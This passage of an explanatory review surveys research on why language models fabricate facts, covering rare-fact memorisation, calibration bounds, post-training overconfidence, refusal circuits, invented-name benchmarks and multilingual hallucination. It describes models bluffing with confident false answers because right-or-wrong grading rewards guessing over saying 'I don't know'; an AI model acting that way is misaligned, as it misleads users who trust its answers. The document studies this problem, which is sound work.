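Researchers can control exactly how often a model sees a fact if they invent the facts themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these texts, varying the wording so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

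One study measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and all the facts about one person take about 47. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 after 100 exposures. At those rates, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures and two million after 100.

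Even at the same number of exposures, a model can retain a fact much less well if the training data contains a lot of worthless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on seven tokens of worthless text for every useful one, it stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as it did without that text. At 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Labelling the useful text can recover much of the loss without a larger model. When they put a special marker at the start of each useful passage, much like the name of a reliable website, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

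Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small model with 44 million weights as it trained on similar biographies. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level achievable from those overall frequencies, without information about any individual. It began to connect particular people with their own details only after this plateau. During the plateau, the model can already write a fluent biography, but every specific detail in it is a guess.

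The length of the middle stage was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The stage was shorter, and learning started sooner, when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, apparently because the model could use them to learn how to link a name to its details. But the model was slowest to learn facts about the people who appeared least often.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that once a model starts learning about individuals, it makes overconfident predictions about people it has never encountered, concentrating its probability on particular wrong details. More training increases the model's knowledge but also makes its guesses about people it hasn't encountered look more like recall.

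### Estimating unseen facts

Experiments show that models learn rare facts poorly. A separate statistical argument addresses how much a model would still have to fabricate if its memory were perfect. It starts from a method for estimating how much of something a sample has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, but it goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose that the training text contains *N* statements about people's birthdays, drawn at random from all such statements that people write. Person *i* accounts for a share *pᵢ* of them. The chance that none of the *N* statements concerns this person is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ, so the expected probability that the next statement concerns someone new is

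$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

This is the missing mass. Nobody can calculate it directly, because it depends on people who are absent from the sample. But the expected share of the *N* statements that concern someone mentioned exactly once is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i N p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ by a factor of (1 − *pᵢ*) in each term, and the total difference is at most 1/*N*. So the singleton rate, the share of statements about people mentioned once, is a good estimate of the missing mass.

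The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 1,000 statements cover 80 celebrities ten times each and 200 other people once each, the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though 71% of the people appear only once. The next statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

### Why a calibrated model fabricates

Kalai and Vempala (2023) connected this estimate to fabrication in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a certain probability make up, on average, the same share of real text. Here, 20% of new birthday statements concern people who are absent from the training text. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would give those statements a probability of zero and be badly calibrated. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20% of its probability to statements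 that are not in its training text. Those birthdays can't be inferred from the text, so about 364 in 365 of those statements are false.

Their simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{fabrication rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The fabrication rate here is the share of generated statements that are false. The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one of the facts in question, and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. It also requires far more possible falsehoods than facts. Birthdays don't meet this last condition because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then 82%, which more than cancels a singleton rate of 20%.

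The bound works better for facts with a huge number of plausible alternatives. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch, where, and why. If half of all such posts occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the posts it generates. They also proved a version with weaker assumptions, but its guarantee disappears if the training set is too large relative to the ratio of falsehoods to facts. *Innovation* (2026) also describes this limit.

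Sums such as 17 + 38 follow rules that a model can learn, so the bound does not imply that models will get them wrong. It also does not explain fabricated references to most publications, because authors, libraries and indexes repeat a paper's details many times. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited storage as one possible cause of these fabricated references. Smith and colleagues' results are consistent with that suggestion, since larger models produced better references.

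### The question "is this output valid?"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reached a stronger result by a different method. They compared writing a true statement with recognising one, which seems easier. Their method also covers questions from users and the answer "I don't know".

For the recognition task, half the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a judge for this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Each kind of mistake by the judge implies errors in what the model writes:

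- If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|. The same statement makes up only half of 1/|*E*| of the test, so the model's error rate when writing is at least twice the judge's error rate from this cause.
- If the judge rejects true statements, they fall in the low-probability group. A calibrated model gives that whole group about as much probability as real text does. But the true statements in it can take up only a little, since each gets at most 1/|*E*|. False statements must take up the rest.

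Together these give

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the model's error rate when it writes, err_iiv is its error rate as a judge, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Specifically, δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and real text give to the accepted statements.

For the birthday of someone absent from the training text, the judge can do no better than toss a coin. The model's weights would be the same whichever date were correct, so one can imagine choosing the date after training has finished. The judge is therefore wrong on half of the missing mass, and the factor of 2 turns that half back into the whole. Using the singleton rate *sr* as the estimate of the missing mass, Kalai and colleagues proved that, with at least 99% probability,

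$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, so the second term depends on the question with the fewest wrong answers. Its numerator is 2 because the right answer and "I don't know" both count as valid. The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that each person comes up as often in users' questions as in the training text.

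If the singleton rate is 20% (an illustrative figure, not a measured one) and the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ = 0, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point, since there are 364 wrong dates. The third term shrinks as the number of birthday examples grows. With 100 million examples it subtracts 1.5 points, so the model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With a million it subtracts 12 points, which lowers the minimum to 8%. With 100,000 the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

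Kalai and colleagues also showed that a calibrated model need not do much worse than this. Their method, which memorises every answer in the training data and guesses the rest, has an error rate of at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples. So under these assumptions, the best calibrated model fabricates between 18% and 20.1% of the time, and a better design or more weights won't bring the rate below 18%.

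### Objections to the bound

People mostly use assistants rather than base models, and Kalai and colleagues agree that the bound doesn't show that an assistant must fabricate. They argue that ordinary training on text leaves δ small, because if δ were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. Post-training has other goals. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore describes a tendency to fabricate that is present before post-training and that post-training doesn't have to preserve.

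A model can also avoid fabrication by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, plus a calculator, that replies "I don't know" to everything else and never makes an error. The bound allows this only if the model is miscalibrated. In the birthday case with 100 million examples, a model with no errors must have a δ of at least 18%. A calibrated base model can also say "I don't know", but only about as often as people do in the training text, which has little to do with how often the model lacks an answer.

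Giving up this kind of calibration need not harm the user. It makes the model worse at predicting what people will write about birthdays, but someone asking for a birthday doesn't need those predictions.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive. A person's name often gives a clue to their nationality, for example, and Kalai and Vempala note that a model may fabricate less about people with predictable habits. How often facts occur only once in web-scale text is also an open question. Kalai and Vempala point out that minutes of public meetings and similar posts contain many facts that nobody repeats, and that developers delete duplicate documents before training, which would leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

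### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by varying the singleton rate directly. They trained simple models on 10,000 rows from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. These models choose each item based only on the one before it, so they can combine parts of two true rows into a false one. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

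That is half the slope the bound gives for a perfectly calibrated model. The result is still consistent with the bound, because these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, and miscalibration lowers the minimum it guarantees.

They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on biographies of invented people. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. The singleton rates in the data ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again fabricated less when the rate was lower. But in a dataset of fixed size, a lower singleton rate also means fewer different people to learn about, so the models had an easier task as well as more repetition.

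The theory also implies that a less calibrated model can fabricate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of 28%, fabrication fell by about 40%. In both GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased fabrication, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Most chatbots have the same basic design as GPT-2, so the smaller reduction is probably a better guide to the effect in chatbots.

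This measure of fabrication comes from biographies the model writes without being asked about anyone in particular. Repetition makes the model write more about people it knows well and less about others. When Miao and Kearns named a person and asked for a detail, the repetition at the end barely changed the T5 model's error rate, while the same model without repetition kept improving slowly. The method therefore doesn't help a user who asks about someone the model has read about only once. It could also make the model mention the repeated people too often.

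### When a common fact displaces a rare one

The risk of fabrication can depend on how often a competing fact occurs, as well as how often the rare fact itself does. Smith and colleagues cite research on knowledge overshadowing, in which frequent knowledge suppresses the recall of related but rarer facts. GPT-4's confusion of the two novels called *Choke* may be an example.

Suppose the training text names the famous author after the title 990 times and the other author 10 times. A model that uses only the title will give the famous author a probability of 99%. The year in the question should show which author is meant, but the model has had only ten examples from which to learn this. It may answer wrongly with high confidence, even though it has stored the right answer and can produce it when the question contains more clues.

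Interference from a better-known rival differs from ignorance of a fact that a model has hardly read. Ten exposures might be enough for a model to learn a fact about a book if no other book had the same title. To separate the two effects, a researcher could hold the rare fact's exposure count constant and change only the number of texts about its rival. If the error rate rises, the rare fact's own exposure count can't explain the change. One possible mechanism is superposition, in which the model's representations of different items overlap. Badhe and colleagues report theoretical work in which rare items are most affected by this overlap because frequent ones occupy the clearest directions inside the model.

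### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers might try to fill a gap in a model's knowledge by fine-tuning it on the missing facts. Gekhman and others found that fabrication first fell and then rose as fine-tuning continued. One plausible explanation is that early fine-tuning mainly teaches the model how to answer questions, while longer fine-tuning teaches it to state things that its existing knowledge doesn't support. It might then do the same when asked questions it can't answer.

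In later experiments, Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on facts about new invented people, and it quickly lost what it had learned about the old ones. They traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store associations between names and details. New facts were hard to add both because they overwrote old ones and because the model already made confident wrong predictions about people it had never encountered.

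Damage to old memories leaves a model with fewer facts to recall, and overconfidence makes it more likely to invent an answer when it lacks the relevant fact. But Zucchet and colleagues' model was tiny and trained only on biographies, so a large model trained on varied text may forget at a different rate.

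## When a model guesses and when it declines

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer instead of fabricating one. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects than about famous ones because it declined more often on the obscure ones. Whether a model declines depends on whether its internal activity differs when a fact is missing, and on whether training has rewarded it for saying "I don't know".

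### Signals of familiarity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Some patterns were active when the model read the name of an athlete, film, song or city it could recall facts about, and others were active when it read names it had no facts about.

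The researchers then altered these patterns by hand. When they strengthened an "unknown" pattern, the model declined questions about subjects it had learned about. When they strengthened a "known" pattern, it invented details about names it otherwise declined to discuss. They had found the patterns in the base model, but the same patterns controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to refusals. The "unknown" patterns also disrupted the attention that normally carries details from the name to the place where the model writes its answer.

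Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. A user's question activates a group of features that lead to a refusal. They are active by default.
2. If the name in the question is familiar, a second group of features becomes active and suppresses the first.
3. With the refusal suppressed, the model gives whatever answer is most probable.

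The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name, because the features that suppress refusal were not active. When the researchers artificially activated those features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

Step 2 responds to a familiar name, even if the model doesn't know the particular fact the user wants. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and allowed the model to answer "I don't know". The model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not produce a correct title. Both studies examined small or older models, and Anthropic's covers only a few prompts of this kind, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how many fabrications it causes.

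Refusal training by Cheang and colleagues shows why familiarity is a poor guide to truth. When they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it had answered with unassociated errors, it learned to refuse most new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of the questions it had answered with associated errors, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead did little better.

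### Why grading rewards guessing

Even a good internal signal of uncertainty does little to stop a model from guessing if training teaches it to answer regardless. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better on average whenever *p* is above zero.

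Now suppose that each wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
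| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 25% (four options) | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Small gains from guessing add up over a whole test. Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each remaining answer correctly. If the first model declines the remaining 40 questions, it scores 60. If the second guesses on all of them, it gets 4 right on average and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first model still scores 60, but the second drops to 28.

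Right-or-wrong grading also discourages vague but true answers. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct for Kalai's birthday, but a test that requires a date gives it no credit, so a specific guess such as 30 September has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh this incentive to guess while the main tests keep penalising models for declining to answer. They want developers to change how the main tests are scored.

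The arithmetic is correct, but its effect on real models depends on how closely developers optimise for these tests. Kalai and colleagues infer the effect from the way tests are graded. Training two copies of one model on the same questions, with different penalties, would give more convincing evidence. A penalty also helps only if the model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. A model that is 99% confident in a false answer will give it under any of the rules in the table.

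### What post-training does to confidence

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that post-training makes confident errors much more common. They tested five open base models of 7 to 14 billion weights and their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and a trivia test. They counted a wrong answer as confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95.

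The first two columns of numbers below come from their main results. The last two are calculated from those results and give the share of all confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that are wrong, base | Confident answers that are wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
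| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of the increase reflects a general rise in confidence, since post-training also made the models more confident in their correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 1,406 confident correct answers to 4,996. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by a factor of between three and ten. This is still a serious loss, because high confidence was a fairly good sign that a base model's answer was right, whereas in three of the five post-trained models about a quarter of the confident answers were false.

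The errors were concentrated on fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia articles had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. On unfamiliar subjects, the base models spread their probability over many names, while the post-trained models often put nearly all of it on one wrong name. When the researchers drew ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, with some randomness, the same false name came back in 68% of cases. The right answer usually wasn't a close second, and in more than 35% of the confident errors it ranked below 50th among the model's predictions.

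To find out which part of post-training was responsible, the researchers tracked a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had published every stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on sample conversations, 621 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Chat formatting explains only some of the change, because three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models when given the same kind of plain prompt.

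Huang and colleagues have an explanation for the training on pairs. The method, direct preference optimization, minimises a penalty of

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where Δ measures how far training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps shrinking as Δ grows, so training never stops pushing the two answers apart. If the model knows nothing about the fact in question, it can reduce the penalty by becoming more certain without becoming better informed. In a long training run on Mistral-7B, a cap on Δ cut confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559. But Qwen3-8B's margins did not run away even without the cap, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

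The paper's figures warrant some caution because its tables give Qwen3-8B either 1,768 or 924 confident errors after post-training, and show Mistral-7B's accuracy falling after post-training in one table and rising in another. Confident errors rise in every comparison between a base model and its finished post-trained version, but for one Mistral model the rise is only about 3.5-fold, so the evidence that these errors increase is stronger than the evidence for how much.

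The main prompts also required a name, with no option to decline, so they measured confidence rather than the choice between guessing and declining. When the researchers allowed "I do not know" in a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. It kept just 65% of its correct answers, while confident errors fell only from 324 to 306.

### Questions about things that don't exist

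Questions about invented names show this choice more clearly because no answer can be right. If a model gives a date for a nonexistent festival, it has fabricated that date. When every question is of this kind, the share of all questions that the model answers falsely is also the rate at which it fabricates when it lacks the answer.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test from 62,411 invented names and terms. To invent a technical term, they replaced half the words of a real one with words, or blends of words, from other terms, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". To invent an event, they joined a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". They then searched Dolma, a public text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, for each result in four styles of capitalisation and discarded any that appeared.

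A few of the remaining names may exist, since Dolma ends in 2023 and doesn't cover everything. In a small check, two people rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. They rated the invented events and works as clearly less specific than real ones.

The researchers tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed well with four people on a sample of 120. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model failed to decline. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published results.

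| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 25 | 13 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 51 | 24 | 39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46 | 87 | 77 | 84 |
| Average | 16 | 33 | 22 | 29 |

Models fabricated less when asked whether a thing existed than when asked a question that assumed it did. Gemma 3 12B recognised more than half of the made-up things as made up when asked directly, yet answered 84% of questions about where they were. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception and did worse on existence than on dates and places. The two kinds of question also differ in how easy it is to deny that the thing is real, since a model can answer "Does it exist?" with a simple no but has to challenge the premise of "When did it happen?" A fairer comparison would ask for the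 date and add "if it happened at all".

One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", contains the name of a real drug. A model that is asked what the term means and answers "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" has arguably just interpreted the phrase, but the test counts a confident explanation as fabrication. This may account for some of the gap between questions about meaning and questions about date.

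#### Larger and specialised models

On a sample of about 2,300 names and terms, the fabrication rate in the Qwen 3 family, averaged over question types, fell from 21% with 1.7 billion weights to 7% with 14 billion, then rose to 18% with 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, it rose from 8% with 8 billion weights to 22% with 70 billion. A larger model has learned more from its training text, so more of these recombined names may resemble names it has learned. But size may not be the cause, because a developer can post-train the models in a family differently.

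Of three models given extra training on medical or legal text, one fabricated less often than a general model when asked about invented terms from its field, and two fabricated more often. MedGemma fabricated answers to 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. BioMistral fabricated answers to 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. The legal model SaulLM fabricated answers to 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for general Mistral. Three comparisons are too few to show what made MedGemma different.

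In Jung and Gonen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B did best on invented names, but they also declined relatively many questions about common real things. Abstentions can also contain fabrications. In 11 of the 64 abstentions that the researchers checked by hand, the model added false information about something related. For example, when asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event was well documented, then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a derailment near Atlanta's airport.

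The commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fabricated answers to an average of 28% and 23% of the same questions, respectively. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Invented names and rare ones

Users rarely ask about invented names such as the Battle for Wagner, so the test's practical value depends on whether a model's behaviour on these names predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Jung and Gonen selected real names and terms that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones that appear at least 500 times. They then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two kinds of subject (terms and names). Abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare names, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones.

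The experiment in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. Models tended to decline when the item they were asked about was invented and to guess when it was real but little known. The experiment used 350 short questions in seven equal groups, four of which allow a direct comparison. Two of the four cover real but little-known items (artworks from local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations), and two cover invented artworks and papers. The questions about real and invented items used the same templates, such as who created a work or which journal published a paper.

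Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in a model's training text, while a little-known one leaves some. The little-known title puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", with too little information to answer reliably but enough that a guess might be right. This explanation would combine the two accounts above. A faint trace might suppress the refusal, and right-or-wrong grading would have rewarded the guess.

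The two results are compatible because a correlation compares rankings and relative distances, while Fan and colleagues compared levels. Suppose three models decline 60%, 80% and 95% of questions about invented names, and 20%, 40% and 55% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet every model declines questions about rare names far less often. A test with invented names would then show which model is the most cautious but greatly understate how often each one guesses about real, obscure subjects. Jung and Gonen ran the same models on both kinds of name, so comparing the average abstention rates would show whether their data contain such a gap.

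The correlation also doesn't show that rare and invented names trigger the same process inside a model. Models differ in general caution, so one that answers nearly everything, like Gemma 3 12B, will have low abstention rates on both kinds of name, while a cautious model will have high ones. The weaker correlation with common names suggests that general caution isn't the whole explanation, but if most models rarely decline questions about common names, the small variation in those rates could also weaken the correlation. The 64 settings come from only eight models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Jung and Gonen also found that most models worded their abstentions similarly for rare and invented names but differently for common ones, which offers some further support for a shared process.

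The two studies also used different kinds of invented names. PhantomBench combines real parts. "Delta Air train crash" contains a real airline and a common kind of accident, so it may itself fall in the middle zone. Fan and colleagues used titles such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which may sound made up. If so, the models could have declined because of the titles' style, and the gap would be little evidence of an effect of familiarity. Using PhantomBench's method to build invented titles from the words of real, little-known ones could remove this problem.

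### Testing the middle zone

A hypothetical example shows how partial familiarity could be the most dangerous state. Suppose a model can answer 0% of questions about names it has never encountered, 20% about names it has encountered a few times, and 95% about famous names. When it can't answer, it guesses 10%, 60% and 95% of the time, respectively. Its false answers then make up 10%, 48% and about 5% of the questions in each group. Fabrication peaks in the middle group because, as names become more familiar, the model's willingness to answer grows sooner than its knowledge.

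Earlier results only partly fit this. In Head-to-Tail, GPT-4 guessed more readily when a subject was familiar, but Llama 2 showed no such pattern. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors peaked for subjects of middling to low popularity, but that range spans a factor of 1,000 in page views, and the models had no option to decline.

Researchers could test the effect of familiarity directly by training a model on texts about invented people, some mentioned once and others ten, a hundred or a thousand times. For certain people, the texts would not say where they work. The researchers would then teach the model to decline questions about people it has never encountered and ask it for the missing employers. Any employer it named would be a fabrication. If the model fabricated more often for people mentioned more often, familiarity with a name would be enough to cause guessing. Adding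 the employer to some of the texts would show how many exposures the model needs before its correct answers outnumber its guesses.

In a second test, researchers could take an existing model, weaken the "known" patterns that Ferrando and colleagues found, and ask it about both little-known and famous artists. If the model declined questions it had guessed at before but still answered correctly about famous artists, the familiarity signal would be a cause of the guessing. If it kept guessing, the incentive to answer would be the more likely explanation.

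## Languages with little training data

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. Two common measures are the language's share of Common Crawl, a free web archive that developers use for much of their training text, and the number of articles in its Wikipedia. The Sindhi Wikipedia, for example, has about 18,000 articles. For translation systems, researchers count the sentences that exist in both languages.

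A language can have many speakers and still count as low-resource. *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (Das, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) classifies Hindi as low-resource, although it has hundreds of millions of speakers. The paper classifies Mandarin the same way, yet attributes models' good results in Mandarin to the large amount of text available, so the label is loose. The measures are also only a rough guide to what a given model was trained on, because developers filter web pages and can repeat text in small languages to give it more weight.

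### Possible causes

A model trained on little text in a language has less exposure to facts that people write about mostly in that language. For example, the birthplace of an Icelandic poet may appear in forty Icelandic documents and two English ones. A model trained on little Icelandic will then learn less about the poet, just as it learns less about other rare facts. It can learn the boiling point of water from English text, but whether it can then recall that fact in Icelandic is a separate question.

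A model trained on little Icelandic text has less practice reading the language, so it may misunderstand a question or a document. If it learned when to decline to answer mostly from English examples, it may decline less reliably in Icelandic.

The way software splits words into tokens could also affect how often a model fabricates. Developers usually choose tokens from frequent strings of letters in text that is mostly English or another major language. As a result, common English words get a token of their own, while words in smaller languages often break into several. If a model had a 98% chance of getting each token right, it would get a three-token name right 94% of the time and an eight-token name 85% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the first tokens of a name often leave only one plausible way to finish it.

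### Early evidence from translation

Machine translation provided some of the first clear evidence. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues tested three sizes of M2M-100, a family of translation systems covering 100 languages. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it had little or nothing to do with the source sentence or kept repeating a phrase. Unrelated translations, which are closer to fabrication than repetitive ones, made up a larger share of the hallucinations in low-resource languages than in others.

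When translating between English and low-resource languages, the three systems hallucinated on an average of 11% to 15% of sentences. Between English and high-resource languages, the average was never above 0.03%. A few language pairs account for much of the low-resource average, since the median low-resource pair had a rate of only 1% to 3%. When neither language was English, the middle-sized system hallucinated on nearly half of its translations in directions with few or no training examples, such as Romanian to Armenian.

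A smaller system called SMaLL-100 learned from the largest M2M-100 model, but its developers used the same number of sentence pairs for every translation direction. Its average hallucination rate for low-resource languages was 2.4%. This fits the idea that balanced training data reduces hallucination, but SMaLL-100 also had a different internal design, so it is unclear which change helped. Its translations were more closely tied to the source text, but they weren't necessarily more accurate.

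The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. More than one in eight of the hallucinated translations involving Tamil contained abusive language. When Guerreiro and colleagues searched the web pages the training data came from, they found reference translations that matched abusive hallucinations exactly. The systems had apparently memorised bad examples and reproduced them for unrelated sentences.

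ChatGPT did not follow the same pattern. It hallucinated on 0.06% of sentences translated into low-resource languages and 0.18% of those translated into medium-resource ones, but both rates are too low to support much of a conclusion about which group is more prone to hallucination. The researchers measured its overall hallucination rate only on sentences with deliberate spelling or capitalisation errors and similar changes.

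Recent models are still weak at translating into small languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash a quality score of 91.0 for high-resource languages and 75.4 for African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. These scores don't separate invented content from clumsy or missing wording, so they don't measure how often models fabricate.

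### Answers from a supplied article

A translation system is given the source sentence, so its errors are intrinsic. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, looked for intrinsic errors in question answering. They gave five open models a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the article. A classifier for each language marked every token of the model's answer as supported or unsupported. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported token.

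| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

For every model, the rate rises from English to German, then Danish, then Icelandic. Because the article contains the answer, gaps in the models' memory can't explain much of the increase. The models seem to be worse at reading Icelandic, or at copying the right words from it.

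Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifier, which they trained on false answers written by GPT-5-mini, may also raise more false alarms in languages with less text. They report its accuracy only for German and Danish, where it labelled about 90% of tokens correctly, so a difference in overall accuracy can't explain why the models did worse in Danish than in German. They give no accuracy figure for Icelandic, which has the highest rates.

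They also name word-splitting as a possible source of error but didn't test it. If software splits every Icelandic word into twice as many tokens, the share of unsupported tokens stays the same, because supported and unsupported tokens both double. It rises only if the false words, which are often names, split more than the rest. The share of answers with at least one unsupported token is more sensitive to splitting, because each extra token is another chance for a false flag. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of tokens at random, it will flag about 10% of correct ten-token answers and 18% of correct twenty-token ones.

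Random false alarms of this kind would make the answer-level rate much higher than the token-level rate. For Cogito 32B in Icelandic, both rates are 18%, so the classifier seems to have flagged whole answers rather than stray pieces of words. Word-splitting is therefore unlikely to explain most of that model's result. It could explain more of the result for Qwen3-0.6B, where the classifier flagged 36% of tokens and 60% of answers.

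### Answers from memory

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), the largest comparison of answers from memory, found no such trend. It tested 11 open models with about 2 to 9 billion weights in 30 languages. The researchers drew 25,685 articles from the 30 Wikipedias, and GPT-4 wrote one or two questions about each, 51,133 in all. The models answered without seeing the articles. A detector then compared each answer with the article and marked the tokens it classified as hallucinated, including opinions and claims that the article didn't confirm.

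Since the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count:

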